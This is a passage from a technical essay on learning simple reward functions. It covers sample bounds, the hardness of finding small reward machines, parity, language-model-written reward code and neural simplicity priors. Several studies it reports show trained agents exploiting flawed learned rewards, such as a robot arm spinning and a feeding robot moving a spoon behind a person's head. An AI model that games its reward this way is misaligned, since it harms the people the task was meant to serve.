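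The estimator behind this upper bound tries every possible set of $k$ features, which takes too much computation when $d$ is large. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Its proven error bound is $k\log d/n$ if the features in the data are not too strongly correlated, and the square root of that otherwise. For a target error of 0.01, again ignoring constants, the first bound requires about 9,200 comparisons and the second about 920,000. Yao and colleagues also report that sparse methods predict better on data for aligning language models, where the features are typically the output of a language model with its last layer removed. This is some evidence that sparsity is a useful approximation there, but a goal that a designer can state in one line may still need many non-zero weights on such features.

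In both this result and the Occam bound, the observer needs less data because she has ruled out most rewards beforehand. Both results measure success on the pairs the person compared, or on new pairs like them.

### From low error to low regret

A machine that maximises a learned reward seeks situations where that reward is highest, even if they are outside the training data. In some of them, the learned reward may be high only by mistake. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a reward model with low training error can still yield a policy with high regret.

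In an example with the three-room building, the door is open, the true reward is one point in B and nothing elsewhere, and the training data consist of single steps with their rewards. One step in a hundred is in C. A learned reward that is right about A and B but gives 1.1 to C has a mean absolute error of 0.011. A machine that starts in B and plans with this reward moves to C and stays there. It earns 1 point in total, when staying in B would have earned 10. If only one step in a thousand is in C, the same mistake gives an error of 0.0011.

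For any fixed set of data that covers every room, a small enough error does prevent this. Let $D(s)$ be the share of the data in state $s$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the learned reward $\hat R$. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi, R) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{1}{D(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big|\hat R(s) - R(s)\big|.$$

The error in any one state is at most the average error divided by that state's share of the data. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards whose weights total $1/(1-\gamma)$, so switching from $R$ to $\hat R$ changes it by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error. This change can affect both the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$, so the bound includes a factor of 2. In the example, the bound multiplies the mean error by 2,000, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 requires a mean error of 0.0005. For a building with ten thousand equally covered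 rooms, it requires 0.000005.

These inequalities allow any learned reward, including very odd ones, and restricting the learner to simple rewards does not remove the problem. Consider the rewards that give a point in exactly one of ten thousand rooms. Each can be written in one line, and the true reward gives the point in room 417. The learner sees random rooms with their rewards. By the Occam bound, about 1,220 rooms are enough for an error of at most 1%. But any two rewards in this class differ in only two rooms, so every one of them has an error of at most 0.02% before the learner has seen any data. A machine that maximizes "a point in room 5" goes to room 5, stays there and earns nothing. Even after 7,200 random rooms, there is a 49% chance that none of them was room 417, in which case the learner has to guess among the roughly 4,900 rooms it hasn't seen.

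A random sample needs about 30,000 rooms to have a 95% chance of including room 417. In contrast, any two parity rewards on 20 switches disagree on half of all settings, so each random setting, seen with its reward, eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 25 settings, there is about a 97% chance that only the true reward is left. Naming a set of switches takes 20 bits, compared with 14 for a room, but learning the parity reward takes less than a thousandth of the data.

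The Occam bound covers both cases if one replaces $\varepsilon$ with a different quantity. Let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the smallest fraction of the data on which the true reward differs from any rival that would lead the machine to a worse policy. With

$$m \ge \frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\min}}$$

noiseless examples, the learner eliminates all such rivals with probability $1-\delta$, and the regret is zero. The simplicity of the class determines the numerator. The denominator depends on where the data come from, and it can easily matter more. If the data never include C and the class contains both "one point in B" and "one point in B, five in C", then $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is zero.

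Zhao and colleagues take a different route to low regret, which needs accuracy in fewer places. They require that the learned reward never exceed the true one, and that the two give nearly the same value to one good policy. If $\pi$ is the best policy under $R$ and its values under the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$V^{\pi}(R) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(\hat R) + \varepsilon \;\le\; V^{\hat\pi}(\hat R) + \varepsilon \;\le\; V^{\hat\pi}(R) + \varepsilon.$$

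The first step holds because $\hat R$ is accurate on $\pi$, the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat R$, and the third because $\hat R$ is never too high. The regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, however wrong $\hat R$ is about places that $\pi$ doesn't visit. Recordings of a good demonstrator cover the places that $\pi$ visits.

Their algorithm ensures the first condition by subtracting a penalty from each entry of the reward. The penalty is larger for actions with few observations and grows with $\log\mathcal{N}$, so a smaller class leads to smaller penalties. The result is no longer a short reward, because it includes a table of penalties that depends on the data. As with Metelli and colleagues' guarantee, the observer still has to choose among the feasible rewards.

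In the three-room example, this caution corrects the mistake about C. If the learned value of C can't exceed its true value of 0, the machine stays in B and loses nothing. But if C is worth 5, recordings made with the door shut don't cover the best policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the machine wrongly stays in B.

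## The cost of searching for the simplest reward

The Occam bound doesn't count the computation needed to find a short reward that fits the data. At an error of 1%, each extra bit of description adds only about 69 comparisons, but it doubles the number of programs the learner may have to try. At 40 bits there are about $10^{12}$ programs, and a computer that tests a million per second can test them all in under two weeks. At 100 bits, a computer a trillion times as fast would need about 40,000 years. If the data are demonstrations, each test also requires working out how someone with that reward would behave.

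No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every reward table. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all possible tables in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would describe the table in little more than 10,000 bits, so the table's complexity could not exceed a million. This proof is based on Berry's paradox. Complexity is uncomputable because some short programs never finish, and no general method can tell them from slow ones. A limit on running time removes this obstacle, but it still leaves about $2^k$ programs of $k$ bits to test.

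A search that exploits the structure of the reward might be faster than testing every program. For several measures of simplicity, however, finding the simplest reward is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

### Sparse rewards and small machines

Finding the sparsest solution to a linear system, the one with the fewest non-zero entries, is NP-hard. *NP-hardness of $\ell_{0}$ minimization problems* revises the proof, following a construction that Natarajan published in 1995, and extends it to non-negative solutions. The rewards that fit a noisily rational demonstrator are the solutions to such a system, and finding the sparsest one means choosing the values $v(s)$ that leave the fewest non-zero entries in the reward.

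The theorem covers arbitrary systems, but a floor plan produces rather special ones, so the theorem doesn't prove that sparse IRL is hard. It does suggest that a fast exact method would have to use the floor plan, much as the search for rarely switching rewards uses the order of time. Minimising the sum of absolute values is a fast alternative that is guaranteed to find the sparsest solution under certain conditions on the system, but checking those conditions is itself NP-hard in general.

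Small reward machines are also hard to find. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin proved in 1978 that finding the smallest finite automaton that agrees with a list of examples is NP-hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a later proof by Zhang that adapts easily to rewards. Suppose a courier picks up a parcel and takes it to a door, and in the recorded examples, parcel 1 earned a reward at the red door while parcel 2 did not. The reward machine must then be in different states after the two pick-ups, because otherwise the red door would give the same reward for both. Parcels with no such conflict on record can share a state.

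A three-state machine therefore fits the records if and only if the parcels can be sorted into three groups with no conflict inside any group. This is the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The difficulty comes from gaps in the records, since nobody has tried most combinations of parcel and door. A three-state machine counts as very simple if we measure simplicity by the number of states, but its table also has an entry for every parcel and door.

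The Occam bound would allow a machine somewhat larger than the smallest, but even that can be hard to find. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that if the smallest machine has $m$ states, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding one with at most $m^c$ states, for any constant $c$, unless P = NP. In 2014, Chalermsook and colleagues showed that coming within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest is NP-hard, where $n$ is the size of the sample. A machine that stores the sample comes within a factor of about $n$, so in the worst case a fast method can do little better than memorise the data.

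Dumitru and colleagues proved that deciding whether a machine with at most $m$ states fits the data remains NP-complete even when the data come from a single uninterrupted run with only two kinds of event and two possible outputs. The result also holds for machines that attach outputs to transitions, as reward machines do. They leave open whether finding a nearly smallest machine from one run is equally hard.

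### A short reward behind a cipher

Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that learning these classes from random examples is as hard as breaking well-known public-key ciphers, whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. A learner that only has to predict rewards doesn't need to output a small machine, but using another kind of rule doesn't avoid this difficulty.

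Suppose each state displays a number encrypted with RSA, and the reward is 1 if the original number is odd. Anyone can encrypt a number with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. With a 2,048-bit key, the secret is a prime of about 1,024 bits, and the rest of the reward's program is a short decryption routine. By the Occam bound, about 71,000 examples are enough to find a reward that is right 99% of the time. The learner can make these examples itself by encrypting random numbers and noting which are odd. But a fast method for finding such a reward would break RSA.

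No designer would want this reward. The theorem matters because a class such as "all automata of moderate size" includes rewards like it, and a guarantee for the class has to cover them. If a designer can rule them out beforehand, the remaining class may still be easy to search.

### Asking for the missing rewards

In the courier example, a learner that can try any parcel at any door can fill the gaps in the records. Two parcels then share a state exactly when they produce the same rewards at every door, so sorting them is easy. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) uses this idea. It keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fills it in with membership queries, each of which runs a history followed by a continuation and records the result. In the coffee task, reaching the office gives a reward of 0 after an empty history and 1 after picking up coffee, so the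 two histories need different states.

Once the table yields a consistent machine, L* submits it in an equivalence query. A teacher either confirms the machine or returns a sequence of events on which it is wrong, which L* then uses to extend the table. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) applies L* to reward machines, for which the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct machine.

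Few real teachers can answer an equivalence query, which asks whether a reward machine is right. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* describes replacing the query with a finite number of test sequences, which can miss an error. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) keeps using the current machine until the agent's experience contradicts it. The paper proves that the agent eventually reaches an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action and its learning algorithm converges, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes. When the rewards themselves are random, *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) answers each query by repeated sampling. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces the observed rewards with preferences between sequences.

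Queries don't help with every class. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* showed that, if factoring certain large numbers is hard, no polynomial-time method with membership queries can learn to predict Boolean formulas or intersections of finite automata. An intersection accepts a sequence only when several machines all accept it. For example, a delivery might earn a reward only if it meets twenty conditions, each of which needs a two-state machine. Together the machines have 40 states, but a single machine that tracks all the conditions may need $2^{20}$, or about a million. The number of queries L* needs is polynomial in the size of that single machine.

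### Reward machines from behaviour

An observer in IRL sees no rewards, but behaviour can reveal the same kind of conflict. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different states of her reward machine. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, write each conflict as a logical constraint. A general-purpose solver then looks for a machine that satisfies all the constraints, starting with one state and adding one at a time until it finds a solution. Such problems are NP-complete in general, but modern solvers are often fast on moderately sized ones. Ordinary IRL is then used to find the reward on each transition.

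They prove that the observer needs to know the demonstrator's policy only after histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. In one experiment, a robot patrolled four rooms of a 4×4 grid in order. This task needs four machine states, so the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps, but histories of six steps were enough to recover the true machine, up to the names of its states. These histories produced 168,341 conflicts, and the solver took seven seconds. Assuming that a repeated event never changes the machine's state reduced the conflicts to 7,264 and the time to under a second.

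In another experiment, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success earned 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0 forever. In both cases nothing the robot did afterwards changed its reward, so it acted at random. An exact search for the simplest reward found a machine with three states that explained all the behaviour but did not distinguish permanent success from permanent failure. The true machine had four states, and with four states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted.

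These experiments assume that the observer knows which events the machine responds to. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption, so the solver must also work out which squares of the grid belong to the same room. On the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million conflicts, which filled about 25 gigabytes. The search used a random sample of them and took two hours.

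A second version lets the observer ask how the demonstrator would act after chosen histories. The observer starts with all histories of six steps, which leave 1,152 candidate solutions, then looks for pairs of histories that about half the candidates send to the same machine state and half to different ones. If the demonstrator behaves differently after the two histories, the candidates that send both to the same state are eliminated. The method needed only 292,000 conflicts and finished in an hour. In 29 of 30 trials, only the true solution and its renamings were left once histories reached 13 steps, while random pairs of the same length left 378 candidates on average.

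The savings were demonstrated on a grid of only 16 squares, and the observer needs the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after any history it queries. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation, not yet a practical tool.

### Parity with and without noise

In the general form of the parity reward, only some of the $n$ switches count, and the learner has to find out which. Write $a_i = 1$ if switch $i$ counts and $a_i = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward is 1 when an even number of the switches that count are on, so each setting $x$ that the learner sees with its reward gives a linear equation:

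$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_nx_n = 1 - R(x) \pmod 2.$$

For example, suppose there are three switches, and the setting 110 earns 0 while 011 and 111 earn 1. The equations are $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, $a_2 + a_3 = 0$ and $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$. Adding the first and third gives $a_3 = 1$. The second then gives $a_2 = 1$, and the first gives $a_1 = 0$, so only the second and third switches affect the reward.

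Gaussian elimination solves such systems in about $n^3$ steps, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it to show that parity is learnable in polynomial time without noise. If the settings are random, the learner needs about $n + 2$ examples on average to get enough independent equations. With 100 switches, that means about 102 examples and a million steps, although there are $2^{100}$ possible rewards.

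Now suppose that 5% of the rewards are wrong at random. Elimination works by adding equations together, so the errors build up. A sum of $m$ equations is wrong with probability $(1 - 0.9^m)/2$, which is 44% for 20 equations. The learner could instead draw $n$ examples at a time, solve them, and check the answer on fresh examples until it draws a set without errors. With 100 switches, each draw has a 0.6% chance of success, so a few hundred attempts will probably be enough. With 1,000 switches, the chance is about 5 in $10^{23}$.

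The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* takes about $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, which is only slightly better than exponential. It runs in polynomial time if the reward depends only on the first $\log n \log\log n$ switches, a class that *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) calls "admittedly artificial". No polynomial-time method is known for the general case. Human judgments often have much more than 5% noise. For example, a noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ who compares a setting that earns 1 with one that earns 0 picks the worse one 27% of the time.

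Many learning methods use averages over the data, such as the average reward when switch 3 is on, rather than combining individual examples as elimination does. Theorists model these methods with statistical queries, in which the learner chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average to within a tolerance $\tau$. For parity, such averages contain almost no information. A guess that is wrong about a single switch does no better than a random one, so the learner can't detect when it is getting closer.

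Which switches count affects the average only through the correlation between their parity and some function with values between −1 and 1. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations, summed over all $2^n$ sets of switches, cannot exceed 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ sets can therefore have a correlation larger than $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$, an unhelpful answer rules out at most 10,000 sets. With 100 switches there are about $10^{30}$ sets, so the learner may need about $10^{26}$ queries.

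Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes each weight according to an average slope, so it has much the same difficulty. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) points out that if the slopes are smaller than the computer's precision, they round to zero and training stops where it started. The theory doesn't fully explain what happens in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theorem on statistical queries allows for adversarial errors in the averages, which ordinary gradient descent doesn't have. The theorem also guarantees only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so it doesn't explain why networks find fixed parities hard too. Gradient descent can still learn any parity if the network is contrived so that the training steps carry out Gaussian elimination.

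Most methods can learn parity when only a few switches matter, because the learner can try every combination. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 switches out of 50, but about 10 billion to choose 10. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that methods based on statistical queries cannot do much better than trying every combination. So even with the same data, whether a reward can be learned depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

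### Evolving reward code with a language model

A language model offers another way to search, because it can propose plausible programs instead of going through all of them. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write reward functions in Python from demonstrations. In the first phase, the model sees examples of expert behaviour, sometimes along with other information, and writes an initial set of functions. The second phase improves them by evolutionary search, with the fitness score

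$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{negative}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $D_r(s)$ acts as the probability that a state comes from the expert. The negative states come mostly from an agent taking random actions. The language model receives the code of a promising function and states that the function scores badly, then writes a revised version. Only the fittest functions survive to the next round. In the third phase, an agent trains on the best reward, and its behaviour provides new negative examples for another round of search.

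In their main BabyAI tests, where an agent carries out instructions in small simulated rooms, Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with GAIL. GAIL trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as the reward. GRACE had eight expert demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000. The table gives the success rates of agents trained on each reward.

| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
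|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Move two balls to opposite rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE could beat the true reward because the evolved code also gives credit for getting closer to success, while the true reward is given only for success itself. The comparison with GAIL is less even than the numbers of demonstrations suggest, because GAIL's network had to work from images, while GRACE's code read a grid of numbers listing the type and colour of every object.

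On four simulated walking and running tasks from MuJoCo, GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls on average to find a reward. An exhaustive search with 2,000 attempts would cover only programs of up to about 10 bits. Using whichever language model did better on each task, GRACE scored 6,085 on the four-legged Ant, against 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On Humanoid, which has many more state variables, GRACE scored 5,921 and GAIL scored 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model is poor at interpreting long lists of numbers. They also used GRACE on tasks in an Android clock app, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task.

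The evolved rewards reached the maximum accuracy of 1.0 on BabyAI and on the Android data. An accuracy of 1.0 means only that a reward gave every expert state a higher value than every negative state, which many wrong rewards can also do. For the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the task with two balls, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both, wherever they landed. Adding a demonstration of the mistake to the negative examples fixes such errors, but someone first has to notice the error in the reward or let an agent make the mistake.

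Most other work from 2026 on reward code doesn't start from demonstrations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for reward code together with code that turns a simulator's raw state into observations for the agent. It thus looks for some of the concepts a short reward relies on, but without inferring a demonstrator's goal. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) criticises Eureka, a 2023 system that writes reward code from a task description, for producing code without interpretable, reusable structure. GRACE does better on this point because, after about ten generations on the BabyAI tasks, it mostly reused functions it had already written.

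### Natural programs and short programs

GRACE's fitness score has no penalty for length, so any preference for simple rewards has to come from the language model or from the use of code. One can express the model's preference as a length in bits:

$$\ell_M(R) = -\log_2 P_M(\text{code for } R \mid \text{context}),$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that model $M$ gives to the code. By this measure, code that the model expects is short, however many characters it has. It resembles the conditional complexity $K(R \mid y)$, with the model's knowledge in place of the designer's. A designer can say "set a timer for six hours" in one line, but GRACE's reward for setting a timer runs to about 220 lines, most of which read the screen and the instruction. A search for short programs would count all those lines. A language model may find many of them predictable, because it has seen a great deal of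 similar code.

This makes it plausible that $\ell_M$ is closer to a designer's sense of simplicity than program length is. The small number of demonstrations is some evidence for this, because eight demonstrations can't single out a 220-line program from all programs of that length, so the language model must supply most of the content. But some of that content comes from the instruction. The timer reward reads the requested time from it, and the BabyAI reward for many tasks reads phrases such as "the red ball", so the model already has much of the goal in words.

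The model may also have memorized the benchmark. BabyAI's code is public, and Sapora and colleagues added the three new tasks partly to address this possibility. GRACE did well on none of them, but agents trained on the true reward also failed on two, so we can't tell from these tasks whether memorization explains the other results. The errors with the doors and the balls count against the model, because in both cases it left out a condition that the designer cared about. A preference for short programs would lead to the same kind of omission.

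A language model can't narrow the search by favouring natural rewards when all the candidates are equally natural. If a parity reward depends on 20 switches out of 100, every set of 20 looks equally likely, and a nearly correct set scores no better than a random one. Evolving the reward one change at a time would then fail for the same reason as gradient descent. If the data had no noise, a model that recognised the problem could solve it by writing and running a program for Gaussian elimination.

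A more direct test would use demonstrations that fit both the reward the designer intended, such as "a full cup of coffee", and a shorter one, such as "a dark circle near the middle of the image". Researchers could count how often the language model proposes the intended reward and how often a search for the shortest program finds it. They could also ask designers to rank many rewards by simplicity and see whether $\ell_M$ or program length predicts the ranking better. Both tests should use new environments and be repeated with meaningless variable names. If the model's advantage disappeared when the names were replaced, it would have come from the labels in the code rather than the behaviour.

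## What neural networks treat as simple

Most learned rewards are neural networks rather than programs. Their weights start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them until the outputs agree with people's comparisons or demonstrations. Training usually has no explicit penalty for complicated rewards. A reward model typically has many more weights than the data can determine, so a vast number of reward functions fit the data. The architecture and the distribution of the initial weights strongly influence which one training produces, so together they act as an implicit simplicity prior.

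### A prior from random weights

A very small network shows where this prior comes from. Suppose the reward depends on two switches, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 for off or 1 for on. The reward model is a single unit that outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Before training, we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from a standard normal distribution. There are sixteen possible reward functions on two switches, and we can use geometry to calculate the chance of drawing each one.

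| Kind of reward function | How many | Chance of each | Chance of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward for every setting | 2 | 27.7% | 55.4% |
| Depends on one switch only | 4 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| One setting differs from the other three | 8 | 1.5% to 4.2% | 25.4% |
| Parity | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the data show that the reward is 0 with both switches off and 1 with both on. Four functions fit: "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is on", "at least one is on" and "both are on". Among the draws that fit, these functions make up about 31%, 31%, 27% and 10%, so a designer who meant "both are on" would get the wrong reward about nine times out of ten.

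She would not have predicted these shares from her own sense of simplicity. In code, "x1 and x2" is as short as "x1 or x2", but the unit produces "x1 or x2" almost three times as often. If she had coded "off" as −1 instead of 0, the two would have been equally likely. The choice of coding is in effect an assumption about someone's goals, though few people would think of it as one.

For a network of any size, the prior probability of a function $f$ is the chance that random initial weights $\theta$ make the network compute it:

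$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta}\big(\text{the network with weights } \theta \text{ computes } f\big).$$

After training data $S$ that the network fits perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

$P(S)$ is the same for every function, so the data eliminate the functions that don't fit and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why networks generalise at all.

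Gradient descent could in principle tend to find quite different functions from those found by drawing weights at random until some fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared the two procedures in 2021 on many datasets and architectures. To a first approximation, gradient descent reached each function as often as random drawing did.

### How strong the bias is

In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated $P(f)$ for networks that compute a yes-or-no function of several binary inputs. They found that it falls exponentially with complexity:

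$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, $K$ here is a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods that compress computer files. It lists the function's outputs for all inputs in a fixed order and counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along the list.

The formula gives an upper bound on a function's probability, so a function with a short description can still be very improbable. Parity has probability zero in the two-switch example, and gradient descent has trouble learning it in much larger networks.

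In the early work, researchers couldn't change the bias much, so the good performance might have come from some other property of the networks. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by using networks with the tanh activation function, where a wider spread of initial weights, $\sigma_w$, weakens it. Their main experiment used seven binary inputs, which we can read as seven switches with a reward of 0 or 1 for each of the 128 settings. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and were trained on 64 settings, then tested on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test half.

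When the true function was simple, networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ predicted the test settings much better than chance, while networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ did significantly worse. Both did poorly on very complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. It failed because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each falls as $2^{-K}$, the two cancel, and each level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, functions of 130 bits are together about a million times as likely as functions of 30 bits.

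The function that the networks with the stronger bias reached most often was typically simpler than the true one. A reward model with this error could omit a condition that the designer cared about.

Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern in image recognition, using fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. A wider spread of initial weights again led to more errors. For the digits, they measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between categories are packed around the data. These networks are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the same mechanism is inferred from the resemblance to the small experiment. None of the experiments trained a reward model. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent success of large language models is probably due to biases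 from the training process, not from the initial weights.

### Likelier by definition, or cheaper in parameters

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* separates several meanings of "simple" that people tend to confuse. One of them, which he calls trivial simplicity, is just a higher prior probability. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because more suspects fit it. If we call a reward simple whenever $P(f)$ is large, then networks favour simple rewards by definition, and we learn nothing about which rewards those are.

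Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, a theoretical result often cited in this debate, has this problem. According to the bound, a function's probability falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. As he understands the proof, though he says he hasn't studied the result closely, it works for any distribution of weights, because one can always write a short code for whatever that distribution makes likely. He is right to find the Lempel-Ziv measurements more interesting, because that measure is defined without reference to any network and the prediction could have failed.

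He relies most on parameter simplicity, roughly the number of parameters a network uses to carry out a rule. A rule that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to improve the network's score in other ways, so training should tend to favour it. The number of parameters a rule uses is different from the total size of the network. In one set of experiments, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalised best had about ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

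Parameter simplicity also depends on what the network can already represent. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to learn, but once a network has both concepts, he sees little reason why pursuing one should take many more parameters than pursuing the other. The relevant measure is then close to the conditional complexity $K(R \mid y)$, where $y$ is everything the network has already learned. Rewards that are simple to the designer may also be simple for a network that has her concepts, but a small network that starts from joint angles and coordinates has none of them.

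### Accurate rewards that fail

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied such networks on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a point with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. The researchers used each task's true reward to label pairs of trajectories. They trained a reward model with two hidden layers on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps. The reward model's inputs included everything needed to compute the true reward.

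| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents did poorly on the true reward even though they scored well on the learned one. On the feeding task, for example, they averaged 277 points of learned reward, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 124. So this was a case of low error with high regret, and Tien and colleagues could trace what the networks had learned instead of the true reward.

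In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. If $d$ is the distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, the position part of the true reward is something like $-|d|$, but the network had learned something closer to $-d$. The two agree everywhere in front of the face. At 30 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −30 and $-d$ is +30, so the agent learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The two rewards differ in code by only one call to an absolute value function, but $-d$ is a straight line, while $-|d|$ required the network to learn a bend where it had few examples.

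In the reaching task, fast joint rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The reward model picked up this weak correlation, which made little difference at ordinary speeds. The trained agent folded its arm and spun, reaching speeds at which the small bonus outweighed everything else. When the researchers removed the joint angles and velocities from the model's input, success improved drastically, and the more of these irrelevant features they left in, the worse the agent did. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the model misused the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on.

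The scratching task bears most directly on whether simple rewards are easy to learn. A designer can describe the goal in three words, "scratch the itch", but for the robot, a scratch means touching the right place, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network received all the necessary measurements but didn't learn this combination, even with more data, a larger model and no irrelevant features. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network tended to learn correlations that involve only a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory, and so missed a rule in which many variables matter, each only in certain circumstances.

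Little of this was visible in test accuracy. When the simulated people made noisy choices, one model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Measured by EPIC distance on the training data, the rewards learned from noisy choices were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect choices, but they were further from it on the states that the trained agents visited.

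*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. It resembles a well-known result from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong behaviour from a correct reward, whereas in Tien and colleagues' experiments the reward itself was wrong.

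*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took millions of years of evolution to solve, a trivial rule that seems to solve it probably relies on a superficial feature of the data. Its method uses a deliberately small network to detect such shortcuts, on the theory that whatever a small network can learn is suspect. This is sensible for recognising objects, but when a designer's goal really is simple, the method risks discarding that goal along with the shortcuts.

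### Training a second agent on the same reward

In many systems, the reward model and the agent learn together. The agent produces new behaviour, people compare samples of it, the reward model improves, and the agent trains on the result. If the agent learns to do the task, the reward model seems to have learned the goal. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch.

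Their first test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they did better, but the new agents did worse.

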